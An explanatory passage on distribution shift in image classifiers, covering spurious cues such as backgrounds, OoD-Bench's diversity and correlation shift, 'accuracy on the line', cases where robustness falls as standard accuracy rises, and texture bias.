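A classifier can have one kind of robustness without the others. For example, suppose it must tell cows from camels, which are equally common. In 95% of the training images, the background matches the label, with cows on grass and camels on sand. The animal's shape gives the right answer in 90% of images, regardless of their source or background.

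One classifier uses only the background, and its developers trained it to tolerate noise. The other uses only the shape, and its training data included no noisy images. At a new source, the background matches the label in only 60% of images. The table gives the classifiers' accuracies in percent (the 55% is also invented).

| Classifier | Clean images | Noisy images | New source | Images with a misleading background |
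|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background only, trained on noise | 95 | 95 | 60 | 0 |
| Shape only, no noise training | 90 | 55 | 90 | 90 |

Training on noisy images taught the first classifier to recognise grass despite the noise, but not to stop relying on it. If noise hides outlines more than colours, such training could even make the classifier rely more on the background.

Ordinary training (ERM) also favours the background. The background's odds of being right are 19 to 1 and the shape's are 9 to 1, so if the two cues make their mistakes independently, the best rule for the training distribution follows the background whenever they disagree. More images from the same distribution would not change this.

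A shift lowers accuracy if it disturbs a cue that the model uses. An intervention should therefore help under two shifts if it makes the model rely less on a cue that both disturb. This would explain why DeepAugment and AugMix helped with both corruptions and paintings, which change texture, but did little for French shopfronts, which differ in design. But networks use many cues and nobody has a full list of them, so such results are easier to explain afterwards than to predict.

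### Diversity shift and correlation shift

Ye, Li and colleagues (2021), in *OoD-Bench*, measure two ways in which such cues can change. Let z be a feature that does not determine the label, such as the background, and let p and q be the training and test distributions. S is the set of values of z that occur in only one of the two distributions, and T is the set that occur in both. Diversity shift is

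D_div = ½ ∫_S |p(z) − q(z)| dz

and correlation shift is

D_cor = ½ ∫_T √(p(z)·q(z)) · Σ_y |p(y|z) − q(y|z)| dz

Diversity shift and correlation shift are both measured from 0 to 1. Diversity shift is large when the test images have features that never occur in training, or the training images have features that never occur in testing. Correlation shift is large when features that occur in both sets predict different labels in testing than in training.

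In the cow and camel example, half the images show grass and half show sand, in training and at the new source. Cows appear in 95% of the grass images in training and 60% at the new source, so the differences for the two labels sum to 0.35 + 0.35 = 0.7. The same holds for sand. D_cor is therefore ½ · (0.5 · 0.7 + 0.5 · 0.7) = 0.35, and D_div is 0. If every animal at the new source stood on snow, D_div would be 1 and D_cor would be 0.

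Ye and colleagues did not test corruptions, but the grain in a noisy image would count as diversity shift under their definition. They also assume that the features that determine the label occur in both distributions and keep their meaning, which may not hold when severe noise hides the animal. Of the four mechanisms behind subpopulation shift, spurious correlation corresponds to correlation shift, and missing attributes correspond to diversity shift. Classifying images from an unseen subpopulation may therefore be more like classifying images from a new hospital than like classifying those in Waterbirds.

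Ye and colleagues estimate the two quantities by first training a network to predict whether an image and its label came from the training set or the test set. They then estimate how densely each set fills the network's internal feature space. Regions where either set has almost no images count towards diversity shift, and regions that both sets fill count towards correlation shift. The table gives some of the results.

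| Dataset | What changes | Diversity shift | Correlation shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terra Incognita | Location of wildlife cameras | 0.92 | 0.00 |
| PACS | Photographs, art, cartoons and sketches | 0.81 | 0.00 |
| Camelyon17 | Hospital | 1.07 | 0.00 |
| Colored MNIST | Link between a digit and its colour | 0.00 | 0.55 |
| CelebA | Link between gender and hair colour | 0.02 | 0.29 |
| NICO | Link between an object and its setting | 0.11 | 0.24 |
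| ImageNet-R | Photographs and renditions | 0.06 | 0.21 |
| ImageNetV2 | New collection by the same procedure | 0.01 | 0.49 |

New cameras and hospitals mainly bring diversity shift, while tests of spurious correlation mainly bring correlation shift. The estimates are rough, however. The value for Camelyon17 exceeds the theoretical maximum of 1 and has a margin of error of 0.80. The values for the ImageNet variants are harder to believe. ImageNet-R should resemble PACS, because its renditions are rare in ImageNet. ImageNetV2 has the second-highest correlation shift in the table, although Engstrom and colleagues traced most of its accuracy drop to harder images. It has only ten images per class, so the link between features and labels may appear to change by chance.

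### Do methods for one shift help with the other?

Ye and colleagues compared ERM with 15 specialised algorithms on four datasets dominated by diversity shift and three dominated by correlation shift. An algorithm gained a point for each dataset where it beat ERM by more than ERM's margin of error, and lost a point for each where it trailed ERM by more than that. The table gives average accuracy in percent, with the net score in brackets. MMD, VREx, RSC and SagNet are also domain-generalisation methods.

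| Algorithm | Diversity shift | Correlation shift |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 70.5 (0) | 63.1 (0) |
| RSC | 71.1 (+2) | 61.4 (−1) |
| MMD | 69.7 (+2) | 68.5 (−1) |
| SagNet | 70.4 (+1) | 62.0 (−2) |
| VREx | 70.0 (−1) | 71.7 (+1) |
| Group DRO | 68.9 (−1) | 63.7 (+1) |
| IRM | 70.3 (−1) | 73.0 (0) |

No algorithm had a positive score on both groups, but the scores are coarse. On PACS, ERM's margin of error rounded to zero, so SagNet gained a point for scoring 81.6% to ERM's 81.5%. MMD has a score of +2 despite a lower average than ERM, because its 4.3-point shortfall on Terra Incognita counted as a single loss. IRM's high average under correlation shift comes from Colored MNIST, where it scored 60.2% to ERM's 29.9%, and it did worse than ERM on CelebA. None of the methods reliably helped with both shifts, though these results don't show that methods for one shift harm performance under the other.

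Methods such as DANN and MMD make images from different domains look alike to the classifier, but this may still leave it relying on spurious attributes, such as the background. *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) points out that such methods often align these attributes instead of the object. For example, a classifier that treats grass in Kenya and grass in France alike copes better with a new kind of grass, but it may still use grass to recognise cows. In the paper's tests on Waterbirds, CelebA and Colored MNIST, some existing methods did worse than ERM.

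*Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) argues that methods aimed at spurious correlations suit datasets such as Colored MNIST, CelebA and Waterbirds because the misleading signal there is simple and changes strongly between groups. The shifts in DomainBed are subtler and involve many features at once, so it is harder for these methods to identify what to ignore.

### Why accuracy under shift follows standard accuracy

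The same models often do well under many kinds of shift, even though methods for one kind rarely help with another. Much of the explanation is that models with higher standard accuracy also tend to be more accurate under shift. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models and plotted accuracy under shift against standard accuracy. After transforming both with Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, they often found a nearly perfect linear relationship. Standard accuracy explained 99.7% of the variation on a new version of the small-image dataset CIFAR-10, 99.0% on CIFAR-10 images with simulated fog, and 98.4% on later satellite images in FMoW, where the measure was accuracy in the worst region.

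On the new version of CIFAR-10, simple methods such as nearest neighbours showed the same linear relationship between accuracy on the original and new test sets as modern networks. Training for longer, or on more images from the same source, changed a model's accuracy on both test sets but kept it on the same line.

Miller and colleagues offer a simple model of how this can happen. The label y is −1 or +1 with equal probability, and an image is a vector x of d numbers drawn from a normal distribution with mean yμ and variance σ² in every direction. A shift changes these to

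μ′ = αμ + βΔ and σ′ = γσ

where α, β and γ are positive constants and Δ is a random direction. Consider a linear classifier that predicts the sign of θᵀx. Its standard accuracy is Φ(θᵀμ / (σ‖θ‖)). Replacing μ and σ with their shifted values gives

Φ⁻¹(acc₂) = (α/γ) · Φ⁻¹(acc₁) + β·θᵀΔ / (γσ‖θ‖)

The first term is a line with slope α/γ, the same for every classifier. The second term depends on the angle between θ and Δ. Two unrelated directions in a high-dimensional space are almost always nearly perpendicular, so this term shrinks in proportion to 1/√d and the classifiers fall close to the line.

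A trend like this can make robustness seem to carry over. Suppose, as an illustration, that the trend has a slope of 0.7 for one shift and 0.5 for another, on a probit scale with zero intercepts. A model with 80% standard accuracy then scores 72.2% under the first shift and 66.3% under the second, while a model with 95% standard accuracy scores 87.5% and 79.5%. The second model is better by about 15 points under the first shift and 13 under the second, yet both models have zero effective robustness under both shifts. Comparing only the two shifted scores would show a perfect correlation.

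The linear relationship between standard accuracy and accuracy under shift requires three conditions: the data has many dimensions, the direction of the shift is unrelated to what the classifier has learned, and the spread of the data changes by the same factor in every direction. Miller and colleagues tested the third condition with noise on CIFAR-10. Ordinary Gaussian noise varies equally in all directions, while real images vary far more in some directions than in others. Standard accuracy explained only 44% of the variation in accuracy under ordinary Gaussian noise, but 93% when the noise had the same covariance as the images.

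The condition on direction fails in the cow and camel example because a shift that weakens or reverses the link between cows and grass affects the cue the classifier has learned. The second term in the formula is then large and negative for a classifier that relies on the background, but small for one that relies on shape. The condition can also fail in a way that helps the model. If pretraining data contain information about the shift, the model can end up above the line. CLIP did so on renditions after training on web images that included many of them.

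Models pretrained on ImageNet fell on a different line from models without pretraining on iWildCam, but on the same line on FMoW. Miller and colleagues suggest, without testing it, that ImageNet's varied viewpoints help a network handle new wildlife cameras but are less useful for satellite images, which are all taken from directly above.

### Where the line breaks or slopes downwards

On Camelyon17, Miller and colleagues found that models with 95% standard accuracy ranged from about 50% (chance) to 95% accuracy at the new hospital. Strong augmentation reduced this variation but did not remove it, and pretraining on ImageNet did not strengthen the correlation between the two accuracies.

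Wenzel and colleagues found a similar vertical line on Camelyon17 and never saw a falling one. In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) argue that the way earlier studies chose their models caused them to miss falling lines. Teney, Oh and colleagues took ten networks trained on Camelyon17 and retrained only the last layer, for one to ten passes through the data. In nearly every network, more passes raised standard accuracy slightly and lowered accuracy at the new hospital.

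The range of standard accuracies was narrow, so Teney and colleagues also trained sets of 24 last layers with a penalty for relying on the same features. These layers covered a much wider range and clearly showed the falling trend, alongside a rising one. When they kept only the layers trained with ERM for ten passes and pooled all the networks in one plot, the vertical line reappeared.

Teney and colleagues found that accuracy under shift fell as standard accuracy rose, to varying degrees, on four of five other datasets, including Waterbirds. On Waterbirds, stopping training when standard accuracy was highest was a poor choice for accuracy under shift. This matters for DomainBed, where one way to choose a method's settings is by accuracy on held-out data from the training domains. Choosing this way discards any model that gives up some standard accuracy for robustness. Teney and colleagues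 do not claim that such cases are common, and say their frequency is difficult to estimate.

The cow and camel example produces a falling line. Suppose that a classifier follows the background in a share w of images and the shape in the rest. In percent, its accuracies are

acc₁ = 90 + 5w and acc₂ = 90 − 30w

so each extra point of standard accuracy costs six points at the new source.

Memorised labelling errors can also reverse the relation between standard accuracy and accuracy under shift. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned more than 400 networks on satellite images in which the region was spuriously linked to the label. With correct labels, networks with higher standard accuracy also did better under shift, so the spurious link alone did not reverse the relation. When the researchers added random errors to the labels with a probability of 0.5,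 the relation reversed for networks that fitted every training label. It stayed positive but weaker for networks that did not fit all the labels, for example because training stopped early.

Their explanation is that a network must use irrelevant details to memorise a wrong label. Each detail has little effect on ordinary images, but a shift can change many of them at once. For a linear classifier that uses k irrelevant features, Sanyal and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the chance that the shift makes it misclassify an image it had assigned to the positive class is at least 1 − e^(−Γ), where

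Γ = k · (w_min·a − C/k)² / (2s²·w_max²)

Here w_min and w_max are the smallest and largest weights on those features, a is how strongly the shift pushes against them, s is the randomness of the shift, and C is the largest score the classifier gives any image. With the invented values w_min = w_max = s = 1, a = 0.2 and C = 5, the chance is at least 68% for 100 irrelevant features and at least 99.9% for 400.

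More data may not improve robustness, because a larger dataset with the same error rate contains more wrong labels to memorise. In a simulation with noisy labels, larger training sets raised standard accuracy but lowered accuracy under shift. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* found that more data helped in a milder setting on Colored MNIST. With 500 training images, a model trained with standard empirical risk minimisation was 13 percentage points less accurate under shift than a model given no colour information. With 2,000 images, the gap was three points. The effect of more data therefore seems to depend on label quality and the strength of the misleading cue.

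Recent models that handle images and text also show a trade-off. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) fine-tuned two of them, Llama-3.2-11B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, varying the share of training images that contained spurious cues. As that share grew, both models became more accurate on images with kinds of spurious cue they had not seen in fine-tuning, but less accurate on images without spurious cues.

### Tests that cannot reveal a spurious cue

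A rising line is weak evidence that models don't rely on spurious cues. Suppose the background agrees with the label in 93% of images at the new source instead of 60%. The background classifier then scores 93% and the shape classifier 90%, so the classifier with the higher standard accuracy also does better under shift, even though it still gets every cow on sand wrong. In this example, the background classifier scores lower than the shape classifier at the new source only if the background agrees with the label less than 90% of the time.

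Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) make this argument about real benchmarks in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* They derive the conditions under which a shift reveals that a model relies on spurious features, and show that the rising line disappears when those conditions hold. According to Salaudeen's earlier paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, the spurious correlation must reverse under the shift, or its signal must become weak enough relative to the noise. Most of the leading datasets that Salaudeen and colleagues audited still showed a rising line, so ERM's good results on such datasets may reveal little about how it handles misleading cues.

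The datasets are still useful. A hospital that wants to know how a model will perform on another hospital's images needs a realistic test, whether or not a spurious cue reverses there. Researchers go wrong when they use the result of such a test to claim that a model has learned to ignore spurious cues.

Accuracy on a shifted test set can also rise with standard accuracy overall while falling on some of the images. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) searched widely used test sets for groups of images on which models with higher standard accuracy did worse. It found coherent groups, some containing more than half of the shifted test set. A search can turn up some such images by chance, so the finding is most convincing where the images visibly have something in common. The cows on sand would be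 one such group, since accuracy on them falls from 90% to 0% as the classifier switches from using shape to using background, even while average accuracy rises.

Patterns found on corrupted images may also fail to hold under other shifts. *ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) used 1,444 models and 29 datasets to test ten methods that estimate a model's accuracy on new, unlabeled images, for example from its confidence or from how often several models agree. Most of the methods worked well on synthetic corruptions but generally failed on natural shifts. One possible reason is that noise lowers a model's confidence along with its accuracy, whereas a model that uses grass to identify cows can be confident and wrong.

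### Is texture bias the explanation?

Many researchers suspect that networks rely too much on texture and too little on shape. Noise, blur and changes of artistic style all disturb texture, so a network that relied more on shape should be robust to all of them. Ye and colleagues note that many domain-generalisation methods that need only one training domain assume that style and texture are the main things that change.

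The results of training on stylised images only partly fit this account. The training helped on ImageNet-C and ImageNet-R, but not on French shopfronts or the unseen subclasses in BREEDS.

SagNet, which Ye and colleagues tested, is a more direct check because its designers built it to ignore style. Under diversity shift it averaged 70.4%, almost the same as ERM's 70.5%. Under correlation shift it did slightly worse than ERM, scoring 85.8% against 87.2% on CelebA and 69.8% against 72.1% on NICO. Ignoring texture does not stop a network from using gender to predict hair colour in CelebA, because gender is not a texture. These results come from one method and a small network, and a method that removed texture more completely might do better.

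The lines that Miller and colleagues found are also some evidence against a general theory of texture bias. Nearest neighbours, random forests and convolutional networks process images very differently, so they probably don't depend equally on texture. If that dependence determined how much accuracy a model loses on a new source, these models should fall on different lines, but they fell on the same one on the new version of CIFAR-10. Nobody measured texture bias in that experiment, and the shift was mild, so this evidence is only suggestive.

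Texture bias is best understood as one case of relying on a cue that may change. Reducing texture bias should help when the shift changes texture but leaves shape intact, as blur and embroidery often do. Reducing it may hurt when texture identifies the object, as scales identify a lizard, and can't help when the shape is unfamiliar, as with a single-burner stove. It could help or hurt when backgrounds are misleading, since a network may recognise water by its texture, such as ripples, or by a shape, such as the line of the shore. Training networks on stylised images and testing them on Waterbirds would help show which cue they use.
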